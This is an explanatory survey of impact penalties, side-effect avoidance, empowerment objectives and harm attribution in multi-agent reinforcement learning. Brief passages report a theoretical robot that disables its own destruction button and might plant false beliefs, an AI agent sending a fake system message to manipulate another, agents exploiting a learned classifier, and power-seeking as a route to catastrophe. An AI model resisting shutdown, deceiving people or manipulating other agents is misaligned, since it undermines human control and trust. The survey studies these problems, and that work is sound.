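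Lindner and colleagues observe that the problem gets worse as agents become better at prediction, because they can foresee more of the chaotic consequences of ordinary movement. Making the agent worse at prediction isn't attractive, since it needs to predict harm to avoid it. They suggest comparing probabilities instead of single futures, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein. A robot that crosses a room may change which days are rainy next year, but it hardly changes the chance of rain on any given day. An agent that set out to cause a hurricane would change the chance of one. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method based on this idea in 2021.

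A cure for a common cancer is a harder case because its impact is large. It would change death rates, hospital budgets, pension costs and eventually the size of the population. An impact limit strict enough to rule out other changes on this scale would also rule out the cure. The designer could exempt whatever follows from completing the task, but that would also exempt any new disease the treatment caused. To exempt the longer lives but not the new disease, the designer has to specify which consequences are welcome.

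A better reply than an exemption is that some tasks require great ability but have little effect on the world. Naiff and Goel discuss Eliezer Yudkowsky's challenge to put two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level on a plate and do nothing else. They considered this far beyond the technology of 2023, yet the intended change is only two strawberries. Many household and office chores also have small intended effects, so a strict limit would leave agents with plenty to do, even if it excluded medical breakthroughs.

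Turner replies that the penalty should apply to how much power an agent gains, meaning the ability to achieve many different goals, rather than to how much the world changes. An agent that worked out a cure and gave doctors the formula might gain very little power. With this penalty, Turner argues, starting with a high penalty weight and gradually lowering it avoids catastrophe if catastrophes require, for example, ten times as much power as reasonable plans do.

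That condition isn't enough if the rewards differ too much. Suppose a useful plan has a reward of 10 and a power score of 1, a catastrophic plan has a reward of 50 and a score of 10, and doing nothing earns 0. If the agent subtracts $\lambda$ times the score from the reward, it chooses the useful plan when $\lambda$ is between about 4.4 and 10. If the catastrophic plan has a reward of 150, this safe range disappears. As the designer lowers $\lambda$, the agent does nothing until $\lambda$ falls below 15, then chooses the catastrophic plan. Armstrong and Levinstein's upper bound on the reward would help.

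Even when there is a safe range, the designer can miss it. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering the weight in fixed steps may take the agent directly from inaction to unsafe behaviour. In the first example, a designer who starts at 20 and lowers the weight by 8 each time would see the agent do nothing at 12 and choose the catastrophe at 4. Smaller steps reduce this risk, but Naiff and Goel add that the designer may not notice when the agent has left the safe range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that people don't.

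### Preventing only catastrophes

Some of these objections matter less if the measure only has to prevent catastrophes, not minor damage such as a broken vase. TurnTrout separates impacts that matter only to agents with particular goals from "objective" impacts, which matter to agents in general. Someone who gets a promotion may value the new position for personal reasons, but the extra money would be useful for almost any purpose. A meteor striking the Earth is an objective impact because it would ruin nearly everyone's plans.

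In another post, TurnTrout calls an event an objective catastrophe if it destroys many agents' ability to get what they want, and argues that most human catastrophes are of this kind. Human goals don't seem as fragile as those of a hypothetical agent for which a single tied shoelace ruins the universe. People can usually recover from a loss as long as they have resources, time and control over their future. TurnTrout also conjectures that when an AI system with the wrong goal has a reason to cause a catastrophe, it is usually to gain power for its own ends. If so, penalizing the system for gaining power would remove the usual motive, and the designer wouldn't have to describe human values.

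Turner acknowledged exceptions to the conjecture. An agent might have a goal that directly values harming people, or might mismanage a power grid and set off a nuclear war. The conjecture also does not cover dangers that arise because many people deploy such agents. In 2020 Turner gave the conjecture a 70 per cent chance of being true and, if it was, an 85 per cent chance that an idealised version of attainable utility preservation would prevent catastrophe. The chance of both is therefore about 60 per cent. Turner gave only a 25 per cent chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

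The mathematical support for the conjecture is also limited. Turner noted that the relevant theorems apply only to agents that have optimal policies and can observe their whole environment. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, raises five challenges to such theorems, including those that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Turner later added a warning to the post on catastrophes that it wrongly treats rewards as an agent's goals. In Turner's later view, rewards shape what a system learns during training, but the trained system need not pursue them. If so, an agent trained with a penalty on power might not be trying to avoid power.

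Even if the conjecture is true, the weaker aim leaves out losses that matter greatly to some people but little to agents in general. If an agent erased the only recordings of a dying language, the language's speakers would lose something irreplaceable, but most agents could still achieve about as much as before.

A more recent definition of catastrophe puts human values back at the centre. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, judge outcomes by the designer's own preferences and compare them with two reference points. The baseline value $V^{\varnothing}$ is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is what the designer can expect from a future that has nothing to do with those preferences, such as a random arrangement of the world at every step. An agent with expected value $V$ is catastrophic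 to degree $\eta$, a number from 0 to 1, if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\varnothing}.$$

In their example gridworld, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent is catastrophic to degree 0.5 if its expected value is 3.9 or lower. They also discuss Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. A random arrangement of the blocks will almost certainly contain no city, so an agent that brings the world close to such an arrangement undoes the work of a player who has spent years building one.

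This partly explains why a neutral measure might work for catastrophes. What people have built is so unlikely to arise by chance that nearly any complete rearrangement would destroy it. But an agent can't use the definition to calculate a score without knowing the designer's preferences. The definition also averages over possible outcomes, so a small chance of losing the city may not count as catastrophic.

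### Learning which effects people mind

Lindner and colleagues concluded in 2021 that all three parts of an impact penalty, the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight, remained unsolved. No existing baseline dealt properly with both kinds of offsetting or with tasks such as driving, and none of the usual ways of tuning the weight could guarantee a safe value. They also concluded that a deviation measure has to account for whether an effect is good or bad. A designer can express this in the auxiliary reward functions, but may specify those wrongly too. They still considered impact penalties promising and suggested, among other things, involving people more.

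Learning what counts as a harmful impact may be easier than learning human values in full. Naiff and Goel observe that people who disagree about whether an invasion is good will still agree that it has a large impact. The agent can also be cautious and treat an act as high-impact if anyone would consider it so. This is reasonable in a family of four, but in a city of a million people, someone will probably object to almost any act.

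Saisubramanian and colleagues describe three ways to learn about side effects. In a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, the agent asks before it acts. It has a list of environment features, such as the carpet and the position of a door, that people may or may not want it to change. It first looks for a plan that changes none of these uncertain features. If there isn't one, it asks a person about a few of them, chosen to keep its possible regret low, and plans again. In a 2020 extension, the agent also works out whether a side effect is unavoidable, and stops if it is.

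Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 that an agent could learn what people want without asking them, by looking at how they have left their surroundings. If a house is full of intact vases, the people who live there have probably taken care not to break them. The agent needs to know how the world works to draw this conclusion, since an intact vase in a busy hallway suggests that people have been careful, but an intact boulder doesn't. The agent also can't learn much about what people want for things they have had no chance to arrange.

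The third method, which Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein published in 2020, gives the agent a second objective and limits how much task performance it may give up for it. The procedure is as follows:

1. The agent plans for its task alone and finds the best value it can expect, $V^*$.
2. It collects feedback on side effects. It may not be able to see the effects themselves, but it receives a penalty in proportion to how severe each one is.
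3. From this feedback, it learns a second reward function that predicts the penalties.
4. It makes a new plan with the lowest expected penalty, $N(\pi)$, among all policies that come close enough to the best task value.

In symbols, the agent solves

$$\min_{\pi} N(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\pi) \ge V^* - \delta,$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the task value of policy $\pi$ and $\delta$, the slack, is the most task value that the user is willing to lose. For the robot that can break a vase or walk round it, the detour cost about 0.139 in task value. With a slack of 0.1, the robot has to take the shortcut. With a slack of 0.15, it takes the detour and the vase survives. Multiplying all the penalties by 50 makes no difference to either choice, so the designer doesn't have to convert broken vases into units of task reward.

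This method can deal with side effects that the agent can't avoid completely. If every road has puddles, a self-driving car can choose the route that splashes the fewest people within the extra time its passenger allows, whereas an agent using the 2020 extension of the questioning method would refuse to set off. But the agent always puts the task first, so if avoiding an injury would require more than the slack, it causes the injury, however large the learned penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable when safety is at stake.

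They also note that feedback is expensive and may be late or biased, and that people and agents may describe the same situation differently. If feedback comes only from real outcomes, the car can learn that people object to being splashed only after it has splashed someone. Asking people first avoids this, but only for effects that the agent anticipates and asks about.

Lindner and colleagues suggest combining a general measure of impact with human judgement. If an action scored high, the agent would ask its designer for advice instead of automatically losing reward. The plant's control system could then ask about the five tonnes of oxygen and learn that they are harmless. But it would also have to ask about the single tonne of toxic waste, which scores lower, so the designer would need to set a low threshold and answer many unnecessary questions. Naiff and Goel propose training a separate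 classifier on people's ratings of impact. This classifier could answer some of the questions automatically, but Naiff and Goel warn that the agent may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

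## Effects on what other agents can achieve

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the acting agent can still do, so they can miss harm when other people lose an option that the agent keeps. Suppose a robot unlocks a workshop with the only key, finishes its job and drives off with the key. If anything, both measures discourage the robot from hanging the key up for the next person, because the robot would then need a few more steps to use the workshop again.

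### The considerate agent

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds a term to the agent's reward that estimates how well others will do afterwards. The agent first works alone until it reaches a terminal state, such as having left the building, after which it can't act or earn any reward. Other agents then act in the world as it left it.

The considerate agent doesn't have to know who these others are. It needs a finite set $\mathcal{V}$ of value functions, each giving the total reward that someone could expect from any given state onwards, and a probability $P(V)$ for each one. The value functions may belong to different people or be different guesses about the same person. If $r_1$ is the task reward, the agent receives

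$$r(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

The numbers $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are "caring coefficients". The agent cares only about its own task when $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, and only about the other agents when $\alpha_1 = 0$.

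In the workshop, suppose that returning the key takes four extra steps, each lowering the robot's reward by 1 point, and that the next worker loses 10 points if the key is missing. Assume no discounting and $\alpha_1 = 1$. Returning the key lowers the robot's task reward by 4 and raises the final term by $10\alpha_2$, so the robot returns it if $\alpha_2$ is above 0.4. If the chance that anyone will need the key is only 50%, the expected loss is 5 points and the threshold rises to 0.8.

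Without discounting, the reward for future tasks that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 is a special case in which every value function belongs to the acting agent. Including other agents' value functions matters because agents differ in their abilities. A tall robot that leaves the key on a high shelf can still reach it, but a worker in a wheelchair cannot.

An agent with this reward may have a reason never to finish, because it can put off a large negative final term by staying. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a penalty of 1 point per step, staying forever loses only 100 points in total, so an agent that expects a final term of −200 does better by staying. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy always finishes if there is no discounting, every step has a penalty, and the agent has some policy that is certain to finish.

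The method also assumes that the other agents follow fixed policies. If the next worker learns that the robot always returns the key and so stops carrying a spare, the old value function underestimates the harm of a missing key. The assumption also makes it easy to overlook harm that no agent causes alone.

### Averages, worst cases and losses

The final term can summarise the others' prospects in several ways:

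| Variant | Extra term at the end |
|---|---|
| Expected value | $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$ |
| Worst case | $\min_V V(s')$ |
| Losses only | $\sum_V P(V)\,\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$ |
| Worst-off agent | $\min_i\, \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V_j^{(i)}(s')$ |

The worst-case version uses the least favourable value function that has a nonzero probability. In the key example, its threshold for $\alpha_2$ stays at 0.4 however unlikely it is that someone needs the key. If that chance were one in a thousand, the expected-value version would need an $\alpha_2$ above 400. The worst-case version therefore protects people against rare disasters, but a single far-fetched value function can also determine everything the agent does.

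The losses-only version compares each value with its level in the starting state $s_0$ and gives no credit for improvements. It is the closest of the four to an impact penalty. If each value function belongs to a different person, helping one person can't cancel out harm to another. But the agent can still harm someone and then do just enough good for the same person to make up for it.

Alamdari and colleagues compared these three versions in a gridworld where an agent plays with a doll and leaves it for others, who enter from different places. The expected-value agent left the doll closer to most of them. The worst-case agent put it where the walk for the furthest agent was as short as possible. The losses-only agent left it where it was, because moving it would have left one of the others worse off.

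The worst-off version requires knowing which value functions belong to whom. It gives each agent $i$ its own coefficient and counts only the lowest weighted result. When values are positive, these weights can have the opposite of their intended effect. Suppose one person expects 10 points and has a weight of 1, and another expects 20 and has a weight of 0.1. The weighted results are 10 and 2, so the agent attends to the second person, who is better off and was meant to count less. When values are negative, as in worlds where the agent loses a point at every step, a higher weight does bring more attention.

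Another version requires only a list of tasks others may want to start and the states in which they can start each one. In a test of this version, an agent had to leave the key to a mail room in one of three places. Two of its five colleagues could enter the nearest room, four could enter the second, and all five could reach a common area further away. The agent chose the nearest room when the weight $\alpha_2$ was 1, the second room when it was 5, and the common area when it was 25. At a weight of 5, access for two more colleagues is worth $5 \times 0.4 = 2$ steps of the agent's time. At 25, access for the last colleague is worth $25 \times 0.2 = 5$ steps.

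### Making boxes in Craft World

The main experiments used Craft World, a gridworld in which agents collect wood, a hammer and a key, and then make a box in a locked factory. The world has only one key, and an agent can leave with it. An agent loses 1 point for every step.

In the first experiment, a second agent entered after the first had left. When the weight $\alpha_2$ was 0, the first agent took the key away. With a small positive weight, it returned the key on its way out. As the weight increased, it left the key close to the entrance and carried extra materials to the factory, losing a further 12 points for leaving extra wood there. The two agents' combined reward was highest at a middle weight. At higher weights, the first agent gave up at least as much reward as the second gained.

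A term at the end of the episode isn't enough when agents work at the same time. An agent might carry a hammer around all day and return it only when everyone else has gone home. For this case, Alamdari and colleagues give the agent a share of the others' expected rewards at every step:

$$r(s,a,s') = \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(r_{ij})\, r_j^{(i)}(s,a,s')$$

Here $P(r_{ij})$ is the probability that $r_j^{(i)}$ is agent $i$'s true reward function, so the method now needs reward functions instead of value functions. The second agent followed a handwritten policy. The results, with $\alpha_1 = 1$, were as follows:

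| Weight on the second agent | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With the lowest weights on the second agent's points, the first agent left with the key and the second could never make its box. The first agent lost 1 point by returning the key but saved the second 90, so returning it was worthwhile at any weight above 1/90, or about 0.011. At weights above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, losing 8 points itself and saving the second 8.

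These results show that the formula produces the intended trade-offs when the first agent has correct information about the second. It had that information because the researchers had either trained the second agent beforehand or written its policy. They did not test how the first agent should acquire realistic value functions, and they list this as a limitation.

### Imagining oneself in the other's place

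Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, use the agent's own experience to estimate how others are doing. The agent has two neural networks. The method works like this:

1. The first network learns ordinary Q-values for the agent's own reward.
2. After each action, the program constructs an imaginary state in which the agent and the nearest other agent have swapped places. The highest Q-value the agent would have there serves as an estimate of the other's prospects.
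3. The second network learns a weighted average of the agent's own prospects and this estimate, and the agent chooses its actions by that average.

If $\tilde{s}'$ is the next state with the two agents swapped, the second network learns to predict

$$\beta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right] + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(\tilde{s}',a')$$

In this formula $\beta$ is the agent's selfishness. At 1, the agent is an ordinary Q-learner.

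In the first test, a robot shared a room with a cat that moved at random. When they collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. The robot earned 1 point for each step it survived, up to 500. A selfish robot had a reason to harm the cat, since the cat was the only danger. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. In the second test, a robot and a simulated human collected nine batteries. The first battery each collected was worth 1 point to its owner, the second 0.9, and so on. The division was fairest when the robot's selfishness was 0.5. At 1 the robot hoarded batteries, and at 0.25 it took fewer than the human.

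The method works only for rewards that the two agents share. A fall may damage both a robot and a cat, but Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into the wall, which would be unpleasant for a cat. The researchers also programmed the swap by hand and gave the robot the cat's position even when the cat was out of sight.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that both agents have the same task. Its empathy term estimates the other agent's prospects with random reward functions, like those of attainable utility preservation, and its side-effect penalty applies when the acting agent reduces its own prospects compared with a no-op. The tests are based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In a gridworld where rescuing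 the person required a detour, an agent with only the side-effect penalty left every vat intact and never rescued anyone. With the empathy term added, it rescued the person 99.8 per cent of the time. In the simplest world without a trapped person, the full method left 99 per cent of the vats whole. The empathic Q-learner of Bussmann and colleagues rescued people mainly when their vat was near its own route.

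Protecting the agent's own options isn't enough here, because the right action is irreversible and doesn't help with its task. But the method assumes that other agents have the same abilities as the acting agent. That agent could learn what being trapped was like because it could fall into a vat itself. A robot that climbs stairs easily wouldn't learn from its own experience how stairs limit someone who can't climb them.

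### Preserving people's options

An agent can also try to keep others' options open without knowing what they want. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) trains a helper to increase the number of states that another agent, the leader, can reach within a fixed number of steps. In large worlds, where counting these states is impractical, the helper is trained to increase the entropy of the leader's future state, a measure of how varied that state is. This entropy is calculated with the helper's own actions held fixed, so that the helper can't raise it by moving around more.

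In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' gridworlds, the leader needs to pass through a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper has no information about the apple on the other side, but opening the door gives the leader more places to go. Across their experiments, helpers trained to give the leader more choice did about as well as helpers trained on the leader's actual reward, and sometimes better. More choice is useful for many goals, but they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee help with the leader's actual goal.

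*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a similar idea to a language model that completes text such as computer code. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation that is sufficiently predictable, as measured by another language model. It then leaves the human to write the next part, where there is a real decision to make.

A person can gain options that are of no use to them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment may give them influence over things unrelated to any of their goals. For example, a panel with 1,024 patterns of coloured lights gives its user 10 bits of empowerment, while a thermostat with four settings gives 2 bits. The assistant would install the lights even for someone who only wants to be warm. A thermostat wired so that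 each setting reliably produces a different wrong temperature also gives 2 bits, the same as a working one.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by whether people can get what they try to get. For person $h$ and possible goal $g$, let $C_h^g$ be the discounted probability that the person reaches the goal if they pursue it, according to a model of human behaviour that can include mistakes. The person's power in bits is

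$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g \left(C_h^g\right)^{\zeta}$$

with $\zeta$ above 1, so that reliable success counts for more than a gamble. Someone who can choose with certainty among four temperatures has 2 bits. With the miswired thermostat, every $C_h^g$ is zero and those bits disappear. But someone has to choose the list of goals, and Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving it from what large language models have learned about the goals people commonly have.

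### When helping one person disempowers another

An assistant that increases its user's options may reduce those of a bystander. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tested this in 400 randomly generated worlds of 5 by 5 squares, each containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that moved boxes. One kind of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped with that. The paper counted a bystander as disempowered if their actions had less influence on where they ended up than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened.

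| What the assistant could do | Maximising empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objective mattered most when the assistant had the most abilities. In the worst cases, the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. The researchers suspect it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze them.

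The percentages depend on the baseline, which was an assistant acting at random. In one of the worlds, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left them there. The researchers counted this as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. Under an inaction baseline, leaving the box alone would count as having no impact.

They also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell.

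A sum still permits a large gain for one person to pay for another's loss. Heitzig and Potham prevent this by combining people's power as

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. Let $\xi$ be 1, and suppose two people have 1 bit each, so that $P = -\log_2(0.5 + 0.5) = 0$. If a robot takes away one person's only choice and raises the other's power to 10 bits, the sum of their power rises from 2 to 10. However, $P$ falls to $-\log_2(1 + 2^{-10})$, or about −0.001, and no larger gain for the second person would bring it back to zero. With $\xi = 3$, the same holds even if seven others who started with 1 bit each all gain.

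Heitzig and Potham show mathematically that, in a small theoretical model, a robot with this objective usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. A designer who wants people to keep control of the robot would therefore have to protect that control separately. Heitzig and Potham also hypothesize that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this made them better at reaching their goals. They did not train any agents.

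### Whose interests, and on what scale

People who share a space often want different things from it. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot cook in a student kitchen. It should clean up, leave some milk and keep allergens away from other food, though students care about these to different degrees. They suggest giving more weight to people who would otherwise be worse off, or using a vote to combine the preferences within a group. Suppose one plan leaves two students with 2 and 10 points and another leaves them with 5 and 6. The first plan has the higher total, 12 against 11. With a weight of 0.7 on the worse-off student and 0.3 on the other, the second plan scores higher, 5.3 against 4.4. The paper contains no new experiments, so it does not test these rules.

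The paper also returns to an earlier gridworld in which Alice has a garden on the shortest route to the exit and loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. With a weight of 1 on Alice, the agent takes a longer path. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, because protecting the garden from another person, Bob, is now worth 200. Bob then has to take the longer path too, and may well think the agent has no right to decide this. The losses-only rule would count Bob's extra steps in full, but a large enough weight on Alice could still outweigh them.

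The weights also depend on the units. If the worker in the key example measured losses in units a tenth as large, a missing key would count as a loss of 100 instead of 10, and the robot's threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.04. Alamdari and colleagues say that a designer could try to correct for this by adjusting the caring coefficients, but that suitable values may be hard to find. Heitzig and Potham address the problem by measuring every capability on a scale from 0 to 1, so nobody can dominate through enormous utilities. However, a goal someone has worked towards for years then counts the same as a passing whim, unless the designer weights the goals.

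It is also unclear how an agent would learn the values. Alamdari and colleagues mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing, and warn that mistakes could produce a policy that seems to help people but doesn't. They also point out that someone could use the coefficients to deliberately harm particular people.

Language-model agents already treat others unequally, even without explicit coefficients. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how five models behaved towards other AI agents. In one setting, a model's jobs filled a shared computing queue, and a second agent could do nothing unless the model gave up some places. Grok 4.3 was the most willing to give up places. Across seven settings, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for agents labelled as members of their own model family, while Grok 4.3 showed less. Cassel and colleagues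 are unsure whether more regard would make such systems safer, since an agent that sees shutdown as a harm to others might try to protect them from it.

Other agents may also exploit an agent's consideration for them. When a Kimi model kept its places in the queue, a Gemini model sent it a fake system message saying that the simulation was over and that it had to cancel its jobs. The models that received such messages generally recognised them as fake.

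## Harm that several agents cause together

Suppose two robots are crossing a room from opposite sides, and both are about to drive into the same vase. Either robot alone would break it. When one robot compares its plan with doing nothing, it finds that the vase breaks in both cases because the other robot is still coming, so it calculates its own impact as zero. The other robot gets the same result. Both plans pass the check, and the robots break a vase that would have survived if neither had moved. The stepwise inaction baseline doesn't help, since its forecast also includes the other robot's approach.

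Now suppose two robots fetch water from a village well, which refills overnight if one robot uses it but runs dry if both do. A robot that assumes the other will stay at home finds its own trip harmless. A robot that assumes the other will go finds that its own trip makes all the difference. If the vase and the well are each worth 10 points, each robot's penalty depends on what its check assumes about the other robot:

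| Assumption about the other robot | Vase | Well |
|---|---|---|
| It does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| It carries out its plan | 0 | 10 |

Neither assumption works for both cases. The loss is always 10, but the two robots' penalties add up to either 0 or 20.

Separate limits for each agent have a similar weakness. In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) note that research on multi-agent learning usually gives each agent its own constraint. They study constraints on the whole team instead. If the well yields 100 litres a day, a limit of 70 litres per robot doesn't protect it, because two robots could take 140. A limit of 50 does, but it leaves water unused whenever one robot stays at home. A shared limit of 100 avoids both problems, as long as the robots know how much the team has already taken.

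Armstrong and Levinstein describe how two systems that each have a low impact alone could have a large, beneficial impact together. An asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it, but a system that has to keep its impact low wouldn't aim the laser. They therefore imagine that one system, Alice, calculates only the x-coordinate of the target and another, Bob, only the y-coordinate. Each takes into account only worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving a correct coordinate changes very little. Both systems therefore give the correct coordinate, and the laser hits the asteroid.

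The trick doesn't depend on the target being an asteroid, but it fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other working, because each would have to explain away what it sees. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that many low-impact systems could together have a large impact. They suggest making each system indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but call this a patch. It might stop systems from cooperating on purpose, but it wouldn't stop two robots that ignore each other from emptying the well.

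### Which robot did the harm?

A designer could instead start from a definition of harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define it as what a person loses compared with what would have happened under some default action:

$$h = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}})\right]$$

Here $U$ is the person's utility, a number for how well off they are. The comparison keeps the circumstances the same, including the chance events. Suppose a disease kills half of the people who go untreated. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, and another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent survive. Half of the patients whom the second treatment kills would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is zero. An agent can calculate the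 expected harm before acting and subtract $\lambda h$ from the expected utility, but it needs a causal model because the survival rate is the same for both treatments.

If the default is for a robot to stop, this definition gives the same penalties as the bottom row of the table. Under it, neither robot harms the vase's owner, and each does the full harm to the village. Richens and colleagues developed the main definition for one agent taking one action, and offer a more elaborate version for cases where it matters how the outcome came about.

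*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a broader test of causation than the usual one, in which one event causes another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. The broader test also allows the comparison to hold some other facts fixed as they actually were, and it requires a cause to contain nothing superfluous. Under the paper's definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than an alternative outcome and also worse than a default level of utility, which represents what the person could expect. Failing to tip a waiter can therefore be a harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

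Under this definition, what caused the vase to break depends on timing. If the robots hit it at the same moment, changing one robot's action doesn't save the vase, whatever else one holds fixed, but changing both actions does. The pair of actions is therefore the cause, and each action is only part of it. The robots together harm the vase's owner, but neither does so alone.

Suppose instead that one robot arrives a second earlier and breaks the vase, so the late robot never touches an intact vase. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the early robot, the vase survives, so the early robot alone causes the harm. Beckers and colleagues reason the same way about a man who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The heart attack harmed him even though the cannonball would have killed him anyway.

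Either robot could have prevented the loss at the well by staying at home, so each trip is a cause of the loss and each robot does harm.

Under this account, there is a harm in all three cases, which improves on comparing each robot with inaction. But the account is better suited to an inquiry afterwards than to a check beforehand. A robot that expects to reach the vase second has no reason to change course, and if the early robot then avoids the vase, the late one breaks it. When the robots arrive together, the pair is to blame under the definition, but a pair can't replan unless someone instructs its members.

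The later definition of how much harm an action does has the same limitation. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) measure harm as the gap between the actual utility and the lower of the default and the alternative. If the owner's default is an intact vase, the two robots together do 10 points of harm, but the definition doesn't divide those points between them. They also warn against simply adding up expected harm across people. Two policies may each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, but most people would object more if all the victims came from one poor community than if they were chosen at random.

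### Dividing a joint penalty

A team's joint penalty compares the result of all the robots' actions with what would happen if none of them acted. It is 10 for the vase and 10 for the well. For each robot to plan for itself, someone has to turn the joint penalty into a penalty for each robot.

*Who is Responsible?* (2024) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It adds the agents one at a time, records how much each one changes the outcome when it joins, and averages this over every possible order. For two robots, this is the average of the two rows in the table, so each robot's share is 5 for the vase and 5 for the well. The experiments used a driving simulator to recreate three safety violations from US road-safety records. An exact calculation soon takes a lot of computation, since 25 robots can form more than 33 million groups. The paper therefore also develops shortcuts.

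A fair division doesn't always deter the harm. If driving straight through the vase saves a robot 1 point, a penalty of 5 is enough to stop it. But if a load of water is worth 7 points to each robot, each still gains 2 after the penalty, so both go to the well. Together they gain 14 and the village loses 10, for a net gain of 4. If only one had gone, the net gain would have been 7. A penalty of 10 for each would make a robot stay at home whenever it expected the other to go, but if both expected the other to go, nobody would fetch any water.

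Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, propose a cheaper way to divide the penalty. One of their examples is a warehouse where several robots carry large shelves through the same narrow corridor and block the way for human workers. The method has five steps:

1. Each robot plans its own task as if it were alone.
2. A central program calculates the joint penalty $R$ for the combined plans. It needs a model of which combinations do harm, either from the designer or from people's feedback.
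3. If $R$ is above a set tolerance, the program finds the lowest penalty $m_i$ that each robot $i$ could have achieved by changing its own contribution while the others kept theirs. It varies only the features that matter for the harm, such as the size of the shelf, and considers only states that the robots can reach.
4. The program divides $R$ among the robots and gives each robot its share as a local penalty.
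5. The robots with the largest shares plan again. They still put their task first, and use the penalty to choose among the plans that do the task well enough.

The share of blame $B_i$ is

$$B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R, \qquad b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R^{*} + \epsilon + R - m_i\right)$$

where $R^*$ is the highest joint penalty possible and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose three robots are in the corridor and the penalty is at its maximum of 10. Two of them could each have brought it down to zero, and the third couldn't have changed it. The values of $b_i$ are then about 10, 10 and 5, and the shares of blame are 4, 4 and 2. The third robot pays a fifth of the penalty for something it couldn't have prevented, because the $R^*$ term gives every robot a minimum share.

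The same term makes the formula work for the vase. Neither robot can save the vase alone, so $m_i$ is 10 for both, and each still gets a penalty of 5. The formula wasn't guaranteed to work here, because Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that no robot does significant harm by itself, which is true of the well but not of the vase.

The local penalties have two limitations. Each one depends only on the robot's own state, so it may keep a robot with a large shelf out of an otherwise empty corridor. The program also calculates the penalties for the original plans, but once some robots change course, they may meet in combinations that those plans didn't include. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore also trained a model to predict the penalties in new situations.

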